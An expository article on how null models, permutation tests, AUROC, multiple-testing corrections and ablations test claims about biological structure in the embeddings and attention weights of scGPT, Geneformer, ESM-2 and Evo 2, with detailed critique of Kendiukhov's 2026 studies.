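# Testing claims about structure inside biological foundation models: null models, controls and failed hypotheses

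## What is claimed about these models, and how a null model tests it

A biological foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on a large amount of biological data (DNA, protein sequences, or counts of gene activity in single cells) and that other researchers reuse for many tasks. The training needs no human labels. The developers hide part of the data, the network predicts it, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the error. To make a prediction, the network turns each gene, protein or stretch of DNA into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers report biological structure in these vectors, such as genes that group by where in the cell their proteins end up, or bacteria that lie closer together the more recently they shared an ancestor.

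If such reports are correct, a biologist might search the embeddings for unmeasured relations between genes, and a user might check a model's internals against known biology before trusting it on a new problem. Neither works if the pattern comes from a confounder, which is a simpler property that could produce the pattern by itself, such as how strongly each gene is expressed. The claimed structure and a confounder can produce patterns that look the same on a plot. To tell them apart, researchers use a null model. They scramble the data, the labels, the graph or the network, then repeat the measurement to see what result they get when the claimed structure is absent.

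### The four models

Two of the models take gene expression data as input. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in one cell at a time, giving a count for each of thousands of genes. scGPT uses both the gene and its count. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) explains that the preprocessing sorts a cell's expression values into 50 bins, and the network adds a vector for the gene's identity to a vector for its bin. In training, the network predicts the bins of genes whose values are masked. In *scGPT*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled a training set of 33 million cells from healthy human tissue, drawn from 441 studies.

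Geneformer receives each cell as a ranked list of genes, without their expression values. Its developers divide each gene's expression by that gene's typical value across the training set and rank the cell's genes by the result, which moves genes with high expression everywhere down the list and genes with unusually high expression in that cell up. They mask 15% of the genes and train the network to predict which of 20,271 genes belongs in each gap. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which was trained on about 104 million cells. Its largest version has 316 million weights.

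Researchers disagree about how well scGPT and Geneformer learn even their own training task. Kedzierska and colleagues found that scGPT, when it predicted from the unmasked genes alone, did worse than a rule that always guesses the mean. They also found that both models' embeddings, used without further training, generally sorted cells by type less well than a simple selection of the most variable genes. Chen and colleagues defend Geneformer by comparing it with a different baseline, which guesses the most common gene at each rank. That baseline was almost never right, and Geneformer clearly beat it. These results don't directly concern the arrangement of genes, but they are a reason not to assume that the embeddings contain much biological information.

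ESM-2, which Meta AI released in 2022, reads a protein as a string of amino acids and predicts masked ones from the rest. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), Evo 2's training data contain 9 trillion letters from all domains of life, and the model can take in a million at once.

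All four networks are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token (a gene, an amino acid or a DNA letter) and passes on an altered one. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Attention is the mechanism a layer uses to compute how much each token draws from every other token.

### One vector per gene, or per species

In scGPT and Geneformer, a gene's vector depends on the cell it appears in, so a gene that appears in 10,000 cells has 10,000 vectors at every layer. Most claims about "the position of a gene" are therefore based on an average of these vectors. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran immune cells through scGPT, took each gene's 512 numbers from the residual stream after each of the 12 layers, and averaged them over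 cells. The resulting table has 4,803 gene positions, but all the biological tests use only the 195 that belong to named genes found in both scGPT's vocabulary and the reference databases.

Averaging discards the cell-specific part of the embedding, which is the part the developers advertise, and makes the result depend on which cells were sampled. When Kendiukhov repeated the extraction with other random cells, the similarity between the two tables fell from 0.979 at the first layer to 0.779 at the last, on an index where 1 means identical geometry. The cells came from the Tabula Sapiens atlas, which Kedzierska and colleagues list among scGPT's training data, so the model had already been trained on them.

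The unit for Evo 2 is a species. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire cut random windows of 4,000 letters from each of more than 2,400 bacterial genomes, covering about 5% of each genome. It averaged the vectors at layer 24 of 32 over the second half of every window, where the network already has 2,000 letters of context. Goodfire chose the windows at random because comparing the same gene across species would have given the network similar inputs, which would have produced similar vectors whatever it had learned.

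### The claims and the databases behind them

Reports of structure in these averaged vectors come in six main kinds:

- An axis is a direction along which genes sort by some property. In scGPT's last layer, on Kendiukhov's account, the main direction runs from secreted proteins to proteins of the cell's fluid interior.
- A claim about distance holds that related genes, such as a regulator and its target, lie closer together than unrelated ones.
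- Clusters are groups, for instance the marker genes of one cell type.
- A loop is a ring of genes with a hole in the middle. The usual detector, persistent homology, links points at ever larger distances and records how long each hole lasts before it fills in.
- On a curved manifold the points lie on a bent surface, and the path along the surface matches biological distance better than the straight line does. Goodfire makes this claim for the bacterial tree in Evo 2.
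- Agreement between models means that two networks arrange the same genes in the same way.

Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen wrote several of the studies that make or test such claims. In two of them, an automated loop of AI agents proposed the hypotheses and ran the experiments. One is the spectral study of immune cells described above. The other, *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026), screened 141 hypotheses about shape and distance.

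Each of these claims, except those about loops and agreement between models, needs an outside record of which genes belong together. TRRUST lists regulatory edges, in which a transcription factor (a protein that binds DNA) raises or lowers the activity of a target gene. Its human part has 9,396 edges, many marked as activating or repressing. DoRothEA also lists regulatory edges and grades each by confidence. STRING scores pairs of proteins by the evidence that they interact, and the user picks a cut-off. Among Kendiukhov's 195 genes, a cut-off of 0.7 leaves 1,022 pairs and one of 0.4 leaves 3,092. Gene Ontology labels genes with standard terms for what their proteins do and where in the cell they do it.

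The regulatory and interaction databases used as ground truth are incomplete and lean towards well-studied gene families, as Kendiukhov notes. A missing entry may mean that two genes do not interact, or that no one has looked. The spectral study uses 2,351 such missing pairs as its "false" pairs, against 589 recorded edges, so every undiscovered edge among them counts as a mistake when the embedding places its two genes close together, which lowers the scores. The bias towards well-studied genes could also raise the scores. If those genes tend to be strongly expressed, and strongly expressed genes sit together in the embedding, then recorded pairs will look close for reasons unrelated to regulation.

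### Three things to randomise

The null hypothesis in a statistical test is that the claimed effect is absent and a specified random process produced the result. A null model implements that process by scrambling one thing, which differs from test to test. The researcher scrambles and measures again many times, then checks whether the real score stands out from the scrambled ones.

Label permutation keeps every embedding in place and randomly reassigns the gene names. This preserves all distances, axes, clusters and holes, and breaks only the link between a position and a gene's biology. It suits a claim such as "interacting proteins lie close together". It cannot test a claim about shape alone, because a ring of genes is the same ring whatever the genes are called, so every permuted score would equal the real one.

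The result of the test depends on what is shuffled. If a researcher permutes gene names, the recorded network keeps its structure, so a transcription factor with 40 targets still has 40 targets, in new positions. If the researcher instead permutes the labels "edge" and "no edge" among pairs, as Kendiukhov did in the 141-hypothesis screen, the number of edges stays the same but the 40 targets are no longer grouped under one factor. Pairs that share a factor are not independent observations, and a null distribution that treats them as independent tends to be too narrow, which makes an ordinary score look rare.

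A stricter version of the same screen controls for a known confounder, coexpression, which is the tendency of two genes' expression to rise and fall together across cells. Kendiukhov sorted gene pairs into five bins by coexpression and five by number of graph links, and permuted the labels only within each combination of bins. The permuted edges then have roughly the same coexpression as the real ones, so coexpression alone cannot raise the real score above the null. Residualisation is another way to control for a confounder. The researcher subtracts whatever the confounder predicts from the measurement and tests whether the remainder still contains the signal.

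**Geometry or graph.** The embeddings form a table with a row for each gene and a column for each dimension. A feature shuffle permutes every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but each row now mixes numbers from many genes, which destroys the joint pattern across dimensions. In scGPT's last layer, Kendiukhov measured an effective rank (roughly the number of directions over which the genes spread) of 1.6 before a feature shuffle and 28.9 after it. More than half the rows in that table are unused slots filled with zeros, which may account for part of the gap. The real embeddings lie close to a line and the shuffled ones spread in many directions, so almost any statistic of shape will differ between them. This makes the null easy to beat, and Kendiukhov calls it the weakest of his controls.

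Degree-preserving rewiring works on a graph instead. The researcher links each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically a dozen, and then swaps the ends of links at random, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. Every gene keeps its number of links but is linked to different genes. In any graph built from points in space, two neighbours of a gene tend to be neighbours of each other, and the swaps destroy this pattern too. A rewired graph is therefore rather unnatural, so both a difference from it and the lack of one need careful interpretation.

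One null model replaces the trained weights with random ones and keeps the architecture, input data and analysis the same. This removes what the network learned in training but keeps any structure that comes from the data and architecture, which can be substantial. In scGPT, for example, a gene's input vector already includes a component for its expression bin, so two genes with similar expression share a component before the first layer, and a random network does not necessarily erase it.

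| What the researcher randomises | What stays | What goes | What a score above the null rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names | The whole geometry and the recorded network | The link between position and gene | That any assignment of names would score as well |
| Labels within coexpression bins | Also the confounder's relation to the labels | The part of the link that the confounder does not explain | That coexpression alone gives the score |
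| Each embedding dimension (feature shuffle) | The values in each dimension | All joint pattern | That unrelated dimensions give the score |
| Graph links (rewiring) | The number of links per gene | Who neighbours whom | That link counts alone give the score |
| Network weights | Architecture, inputs, analysis | Everything learned | That an untrained network scores as well |

A score that beats one of these nulls may not beat another. For example, Kendiukhov applied persistent homology to scGPT and, in lung tissue, found more loop structure than in feature-shuffled embeddings at 11 of 12 layers. Under rewiring, the signal was significant in none of 24 tests. These results can both be correct because the two nulls test different things.

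The feature shuffle in the spectral study shows that the dimensions of scGPT's trained embeddings are correlated, which nobody doubted. It doesn't show that scGPT's compression onto a few directions is "learned, not architectural", as Kendiukhov concludes. Testing that requires running scGPT with random weights to see whether an untrained model compresses its inputs too.

Work on language models shows that the choice of null model can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which a dead salmon was put in a brain scanner and shown photographs of people, and regions of its brain seemed to respond to social emotion. The paper describes an experiment in which probes, which are simple classifiers, were trained on embeddings from the language model BERT to predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did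 far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Guessing was the wrong comparison because the words of a review already contain much of what a probe needs to recognise a favourable one. Random-weight baselines are rarer for biological models, but Kedzierska and colleagues compared scGPT with an untrained version and found that training improved the median score for sorting cells by type.

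### From null scores to a p-value

Suppose the researcher has the real score and *B* scores from scrambled versions. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

The added 1 counts the real score itself. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is one more draw from the same process as the null scores, so it is equally likely to have any rank among all *B* + 1 draws. Without the 1, a real score higher than every null score would get p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

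The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(*B* + 1), when no null score is as high as the real one. With *B* = 20, this minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single null score that reaches the real one raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. Twenty shuffles can therefore support a claim at the customary 0.05 threshold only if the real score beats all of them. With *B* = 999, the minimum is 0.001, and p stays at or below 0.05 if no more than 49 null scores reach the real one.

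This arithmetic can be used to check published figures. For loops in lung tissue, Kendiukhov compared each layer with 20 feature shuffles and reports p = 0.006 for the top one. Counting 20 shuffles cannot give a value that low. It would require fitting a smooth curve to the 20 null scores or pooling shuffles across conditions, and either adds an assumption. The real score was 3.21 standard deviations above the null mean, so the effect may well be there, but the shuffles alone support only p < 0.05. The spectral study leaves out the added 1. It reports p = 0.004 from 500 permutations, which means that 2 of them reached the real score, and the formula above gives 3/501, or 0.006. The omission makes little difference there, but it matters more where the same paper reports p < 0.001 from 500 random draws, because the lowest possible value is 0.002.

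### AUROC and null-gap on six gene pairs

The score itself is very often an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Take six invented gene pairs, three of them recorded regulatory edges, and score each by the similarity of its two embeddings:

| Pair | Recorded edge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
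| 1 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.7 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.4 |
| 5 | no | 0.3 |
| 6 | no | 0.2 |

Each of the three true pairs can be compared with each of the three false ones, giving nine comparisons. Pairs 1 and 2 rank above all three false pairs. Pair 4 ranks above pairs 5 and 6 but below pair 3. The true pair ranks higher in 8 of the 9 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.89, which looks excellent.

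Permuting the labels can place the three edges on the six pairs in 20 ways, few enough to list them all. One labelling scores 9/9, the real one scores 8/9, and the other eighteen score 7/9 or less. Two of the 20 labellings score at least as high as the real one, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. The list already includes the real labelling, so nothing needs to be added to the count.

The null-gap makes the same comparison in the units of the effect. It is the observed effect minus the 95th percentile of the effects under the null. Here 19 of the 20 labellings give an AUROC of 8/9 or less, so the 95th percentile is 0.89, the same as the observed AUROC, and the null-gap is zero. An AUROC of 0.89 on six pairs is therefore compatible with chance. Only an AUROC of 1.00 would have given a positive null-gap, of 0.11.

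In the 141-hypothesis screen, Kendiukhov applies the null-gap to the gain in AUROC over a baseline, and a positive value means that the null does not explain the gain. The strictest audit uses the highest 95th percentile across all the null families. The null-gap is less stable when *B* is small, because the 95th percentile of 20 null scores depends on the top one or two, and another 20 shuffles could move it noticeably.

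With thousands of pairs, by contrast, even a weak effect can be statistically significant. If the pairs were independent, an AUROC of about 0.52 would pass the 5% threshold with 589 edges and 2,351 non-edges. The best edge-level AUROC in the spectral study is 0.602, which means a true edge outranks a non-edge about six times in ten. That is well above chance but still a poor guide to any particular edge.

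### Many tests at once

At a threshold of 0.05, about one false hypothesis in twenty will look significant by chance. The spectral study tested 183 hypotheses, so about nine would have looked significant even if all of them were false. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he applied no correction for multiple testing across them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. For 183 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00027. A test with 999 permutations cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so no result could pass, however strong the effect. A researcher would need at least 3,659 permutations per test.

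The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below a chosen level, such as 5%. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and finds the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below that threshold. The researcher then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. For example, of the five p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, four are significant at the 5% level without correction. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all five and accepts one. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and accepts three.

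Both procedures need an accurate count of the tests run, which is hard to get when an automated loop picks each new hypothesis based on the last results. Repeated results can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. These papers often report an effect as "significant at 12 of 12 layers", but each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. In scGPT, the order of genes along the main axis correlates at 0.929, on average, between one layer and the next, so significance at all twelve layers is closer to one result than to twelve independent ones.

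## Attention weights read as maps of gene regulation

Attention gives every pair of genes in a cell a weight, so it is an obvious place to look for a regulatory network. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. scGPT has 96 heads (12 layers of 8), and the largest Geneformer has 324 (18 layers of 18).

The claim is that a high weight between a transcription factor and another gene indicates that the factor regulates the gene. According to the Geneformer documentation, the model encoded "network hierarchy in the attention weights" during pretraining. Two reviews, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* and *Foundation models in omics research*, repeat the claim. The usual recipe is simple, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, write it as a formula:

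s_ij = Σ_l Att^(l)_ij

Here Att^(l)_ij is the attention weight between genes *i* and *j* in layer *l*, and the sum over layers is the score for the edge. Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, instead took only scGPT's last layer and averaged its heads over about a thousand cells of one type.

Attention weights might reflect gene regulation because attending to a masked gene's regulator helps a network predict the masked gene. But attending to any gene whose expression rises and falls with the masked gene's, such as another target of the same transcription factor, helps just as much, and training does not favour regulators over other coexpressed genes. Attention could also simply be higher for strongly expressed genes. The test is therefore whether attention contains information about a pair of genes beyond what coexpression and the properties of each gene provide.

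Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, ran that test on both models, with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. *BMC Genomics* published the study in July 2026. A February preprint, Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), has the same main numbers but draws a broader conclusion, roughly that attention captures co-expression. The journal version concludes only that attention adds nothing to the prediction of knockdown effects. The count of 37 slightly overstates the work on attention, because several of the analyses, such as the comparison of human with mouse, use correlations between genes and not attention. Of the 153 tests, 95 have a p-value, and 63 of those remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

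### Predicting what a knockdown changes

The main data come from CRISPRi, a technique that represses a chosen gene in living cells. The dataset covers more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and 2,024 repressed genes. For each repressed gene, Kendiukhov scored every other gene by the attention weight between the two, computed in 2,000 unperturbed cells. He then calculated how well the scores separated genes whose expression changed from genes whose expression didn't.

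Across 280 knockdowns, Geneformer's attention had a mean AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation between the two genes' expression in the same cells. The attention came from layer 13, which was chosen beforehand because it agreed best with TRRUST in a separate set of brain cells. When the layer was instead chosen on some knockdowns and scored on others, layer 15 reached 0.743, but its attention still beat correlation in only 161 of the 280.

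He then tried three properties of the target gene alone: its variance across cells, its mean expression, and its dropout rate, the share of cells in which its count is zero. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.81 for dropout to 0.88 for variance. Each property ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene is repressed, yet it predicts the effects of a knockdown far better than attention does. Kendiukhov's explanation is that strongly expressed and variable genes pass the threshold for a detectable change more easily, whatever the cause of the change.

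A weak predictor can still add information that a stronger one lacks, so he also tested whether attention or correlation improved predictions based on the three gene-level properties. He took all 280 × 1,999 = 559,720 combinations of knockdown and target gene, of which 2.8% showed a change, and trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the knockdowns to predict the changes in the rest. With the gene-level properties alone, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. The result held when he also kept target genes out of the training data, and when he replaced the regression with boosted decision trees, which can pick up interactions between features.

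Kendiukhov argues that 559,720 observations give more than 99% power to detect a gain of 0.005. That count is misleading because the pairs within a knockdown aren't independent and there are only 280 knockdowns. The narrow interval is better evidence, and it makes a gain of any practical size unlikely.

Another test of the same problem used propensity matching, which paired each gene that changed with five genes that didn't but had similar mean, variance and dropout rate. If attention only tracks those three properties, its score should fall to chance (0.5) among matched genes. The score fell clearly, from 0.704 to 0.609, but remained clearly above chance. In the same matched set, adding attention to the gene-level properties did not improve the prediction (a gain of 0.000).

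These two results are hard to reconcile. If the matching had worked perfectly, the gene-level properties would not help prediction in the matched set, and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should improve on them. The matching may have left some differences in these properties. The two numbers may also measure different things, because 0.609 is an average of AUROCs within single knockdowns, while the regression pools all knockdowns and depends on the attention scores being comparable between them. If the scores aren't comparable, the regression could miss a modest signal that exists within each knockdown.

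### The match to TRRUST, and two figures that seem to conflict

Attention also scores above chance against the regulatory edges in TRRUST. To find out how much of this comes from expression, Kendiukhov regressed each gene pair's attention score on the expression properties of its genes and scored the residuals. In K562 cells, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of its margin over the chance level of 0.5 (he reports 76%). Under the same treatment, the AUROC for correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

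A linear regression on expression explained only 3% of the variance in attention scores, yet that part accounts for most of the agreement with TRRUST. If the real targets of transcription factors tend to be strongly expressed, subtracting it can also remove the signal that regulation shares with expression.

Both versions of the study also report that 97% of the TRRUST signal remains after controlling for expression. The preprint's supplement resolves the apparent contradiction by showing that the 97% and the 76% come from different analyses. For the 97%, Kendiukhov correlated a pair's attention with its presence in TRRUST, then repeated the calculation with the pair's coexpression held constant. The correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.353, so 97% of it remained. The regression behind the 76% instead controls for each gene's individual expression, which differs from coexpression because two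 genes can both be strongly expressed without being coexpressed.

So attention isn't just a copy of coexpression, and the preprint's own evidence contradicts its title. Kendiukhov more or less concedes this in the supplement, where he calls gene-level features the dominant confounder, and the journal version has a new title. But the 97% doesn't show that the signal is regulatory, because that analysis doesn't control for gene-level features.

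Part of the agreement also comes from how unevenly TRRUST's links are distributed. Some transcription factors have many recorded targets and some genes have many recorded regulators, so a score that favours such genes does well without any information about which gene regulates which. Degree-preserving rewiring of TRRUST measures this effect. The journal article reports an AUROC of 0.69 under rewiring against 0.76 observed, but according to the preprint's supplement those numbers are for correlation scores rather than attention. For attention in K562 cells, the AUROC is 0.63 on the rewired network and about 0.66 on the real one, a difference that is just significant (p = 0.046 after correction).

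### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

An ablation tests whether the model depends on the heads that agree with known regulation. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by their AUROC against TRRUST. The best five scored between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58. He then set the output of selected heads to zero while the model processed unperturbed cells, and repeated the knockdown test.

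| Heads set to zero | Change in AUROC (from 0.704) | p (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 best against TRRUST | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| 20 best | −0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 50 best | −0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random | −0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | −0.0071 | < 0.00000001 |
| 50 random | −0.0002 | 0.35 |
| 5 worst | +0.0025 | 0.005 |
| All 18 in layer 14 | 0.0000 | – |

Removing the 50 most "regulatory" attention heads had no measurable effect, but removing 20 random heads did harm. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones and that the useful computation is spread redundantly across the network.

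A null result like this is informative only if the ablation changed something inside the model. Switching off a head whose output was already near zero would have no effect, and the test would show nothing about regulation. Fidelity checks therefore measured how far each intervention moved the model's embeddings and its logits (the raw scores from which the model predicts a masked gene), using cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The largest shift in the embeddings ranged from 0.023 to 0.190 across six interventions. Disrupting heads that agree with TRRUST moved the logits 23 times as far as disrupting the same number of random heads. These shifts indicate that the interventions changed the model's internal state, even though the AUROC did not change.

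This argument has several problems. According to the preprint's table of tests, three of the six interventions in the fidelity checks replaced a head's attention weights with equal weights, and the other three switched off feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each gene's vector separately, so none of them tested the zeroing of heads. The random heads are also an inconsistent comparison. Removing twenty of them did harm but removing fifty did not, and at fifty the regulatory heads caused the larger drop. In an earlier round of three random draws, only one lowered the score significantly. All the changes are below 0.01, and they seem to depend on which heads are drawn.

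The most serious problem is where the test measures its score. It uses attention weights from inside the network, apparently from layer 13, since the baseline of 0.704 is that layer's value. Later steps in the network can't alter those weights. This would explain why switching off all of layer 14 changed the AUROC by exactly zero, as did switching off the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, which come after layer 13's attention. Switching off the feed-forward block in layer 8, which comes before it, lowered the AUROC by 0.005.

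The heads that agree best with TRRUST probably sit mostly in late layers, where the agreement is generally highest. A random draw of 20 would include about 14 heads from before layer 13. So the regulatory heads may look dispensable because many of them come too late to affect the measurement. The logits come at the very end of the network, so a large shift in them doesn't show that the attention weights at layer 13 could have moved. If anything, the 23-fold difference suggests that the regulatory heads matter more than random ones for what Geneformer actually predicts. (The timing doesn't explain why 50 random heads had no effect, so it can't be the whole story.)

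The journal version adds an ablation of scGPT, scored against TRRUST. In immune cells, removing the 20 best heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039, while removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063 on average. In brain cells, the drops were 0.101 and 0.067, respectively. Neither difference is larger than the spread between random draws. Kendiukhov presents this as a replication of the Geneformer result, but here removing the best heads does reduce performance, about as much as removing random ones. The scGPT experiment is the cleaner of the two, and it supports the more modest conclusion that agreement with TRRUST doesn't identify especially important heads.

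### The cells in which attention wins

In RPE1, a cell line from the retinal epithelium, attention at layer 15 outperformed correlation over more than 1,100 knockdowns, with an AUROC of 0.748 versus 0.658. Attention's lead was smaller at layer 13 (0.036) and larger at layer 6 (0.118). In a K562 dataset that Kendiukhov labels as gene activation, attention did worse than correlation, with an AUROC of 0.55 versus 0.65.

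If attention contains regulatory information that correlation misses, RPE1 is the place to look for it. He therefore repeated the K562 tests there:

| AUROC for knockdown effects | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
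| Attention, matched genes | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Correlation, matched genes | 0.574 | 0.561 |

The last two rows best support his reading. Among genes with similar expression, attention's lead over correlation shrinks from 0.090 to 0.007. Most of the lead must therefore come from the properties that the matching equalised, so attention is a better proxy than correlation for a target gene's variance and expression. Residualisation also supports his reading, as it cut attention's agreement with TRRUST in RPE1 from 0.722 to 0.527, a loss of 88% of the part above chance.

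The lead also depends on which genes are in the comparison. The RPE1 analysis included every repressed gene, even those that hardly vary between cells, while the K562 analysis kept only the 2,000 most variable genes. When Kendiukhov restricted RPE1 in the same way, 418 knockdowns remained and attention led by 0.168. The journal article reports this as strengthening the result. The preprint's supplement adds that attention was 0.024 behind for those same 418 knockdowns when the full set of genes was used. Because the difference changes sign with the gene list, it is a poor basis for any claim about what the model has learned.

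### Whether the knockdown test could have found regulation

In the preprint, Kendiukhov admitted that he had no decisive positive control. Without one, a null result may only mean that the test cannot detect a real effect. In the journal version, he added two controls and stated that they rule out this explanation.

One of them is a simulation with 300 genes and 20 transcription factors, each with six to eight direct targets. He rescaled the expression of every gene so that variance carried no information about the targets. The procedure then found the planted edges, with gains in AUROC between 0.45 and 0.52, and found almost nothing when he shuffled the labels. But a gain of about 0.5 takes prediction from chance to near-perfect. In the real data, the gene-level properties already reach an AUROC of 0.895, and a regulatory signal might add 0.01. The simulation shows that the procedure detects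 a very strong signal when the confounder is absent. It still needs to be tested on a weak signal with the confounder left in.

The other control uses real data from nine transcription factors with at least four recorded targets each. Attention at layer 13 separated their targets from other genes with a mean AUROC of 0.654, and all nine were above chance. This control doesn't involve knockdowns, so it can't show that the knockdown test is sensitive. It also doesn't adjust for expression, which accounted for three quarters of the TRRUST signal at the same layer. A decisive control would use knockdowns whose direct targets are well established. Real datasets often lack a reliable record of direct targets, so *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a simulated gene network.

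Even a perfectly sensitive knockdown test would address a different question from the original claim. A transcription factor can directly regulate a gene whose expression barely changes when the factor is knocked down, because another regulator compensates. Many genes that do change are several steps away from the repressed one. The journal version separates direct regulation from response to a knockdown, and Kendiukhov writes that his null result doesn't exclude a sparse signal of direct regulation in attention. I would give that caveat more weight than the ablations.

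### What attention recovers from the databases

The evidence that attention weights reflect direct regulation is mildly positive. Across Geneformer's layers in K562 cells, agreement with TRRUST is already at an AUROC of 0.69 in the second layer, peaks at 0.75 in layer 15, against 0.65 for correlation, and falls to 0.66 in the last layer. Agreement with STRING's protein interactions is highest in the first layer, at 0.64, then drops to 0.52 and is back at 0.57 by layer 13. Kendiukhov marks the analysis as exploratory and describes the pattern as a clean hierarchy, with protein interactions early and regulation late, but the scores are less orderly than that.

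An AUROC of 0.75 also makes attention look more useful to a biologist seeking candidate regulations than it would be in practice. Only 175 edges recorded in TRRUST fall among the 2,000 genes in this analysis, out of about two million possible pairs. In Kendiukhov's enrichment test, none of these edges was among the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention at any layer he examined. A random choice of 1,000 pairs would contain only about 0.09 of an edge on average, so this result doesn't count against attention as such.

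The scores also vary widely with the setting. scGPT's attention has an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 against TRRUST in kidney cells and about 0.5 in brain cells. The candidate pairs in the kidney analysis include every ordered pair of genes, and most start from a gene that isn't a transcription factor, so a score can probably do well just by favouring pairs that start from one. In brain cells, two dedicated tools for inferring regulatory networks, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, also scored about 0.52, so the near-chance result there may be due more to the benchmark than to attention.

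As a remedy, Kendiukhov proposes grouping the cells by state, scoring the gene pairs within each group, and keeping the highest score. He reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of TRRUST edges in brain cells, but in the preprint's supplement that figure appears in a table of simulated cells. The table for Geneformer's attention in real brain cells shows a gain in AUROC of at most 0.060, and none at layer 13, the best layer.

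Other researchers think the averaging is the problem. Kalfon and colleagues point out that some heads in a large network contain mostly random connections. For scPRINT, their own single-cell model, they use half of a database of known gene connections to select heads, then apply those heads to the other half and to other cell types. Qi and colleagues agree that summed attention performs badly, sometimes no better than random, but argue that the models still contain regulatory knowledge. They set one gene's input to a series of artificial values, record how the model's prediction for another gene changes, and train a classifier to infer regulatory edges from those changes. They report that this clearly outperforms the older methods, including on genes and datasets the classifier hasn't seen.

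Both approaches learn from recorded edges, which are biased towards well-studied genes. A set of heads or a classifier could pick up that bias instead of regulation, and the bias would carry over to new genes just as well. One could test for this by giving the same classifier only each gene's mean expression, variance and dropout rate, then measuring how much adding the model's responses improves its predictions.

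## Biological axes in scGPT's gene embeddings

After attention had added little, Kendiukhov turned to scGPT's residual stream. In the spectral study, he concludes that the model arranges genes in a "biological coordinate system". His evidence comes from one model, a sample of immune cells and 195 named genes, 51 of them transcription factors.

### How singular value decomposition finds an axis

The averaged embeddings at one layer form a table with 195 rows (genes) and 512 columns (dimensions). The researcher subtracts each column's mean and splits the resulting matrix X into three factors:

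X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, or axes, in the 512-dimensional space. Axis 1 is the direction along which the genes spread the most, axis 2 is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to axis 1, and so on. S holds the singular values s₁, s₂, … in decreasing order, and axis *k* accounts for a share s_k² / Σ s_i² of the total variance. A gene's position on an axis is the dot product of its centred embedding with the corresponding column of V.

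As an example, suppose four invented genes have two-dimensional embeddings at (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). They spread out most along the diagonal, so the diagonal is axis 1. Their positions along it are 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12, and their positions at right angles to it are 0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. The squared positions add up to 18 along the diagonal and 2 across it, so axis 1 has 90% of the variance (18 of 20).

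The decomposition uses no biological information and returns axes for any table, even one filled with random numbers. The researcher then gives each axis a biological meaning by looking at which genes lie at its two ends. Kendiukhov ran the decomposition separately at every layer, so axis 3 at one layer may be a different direction from axis 3 at the next.

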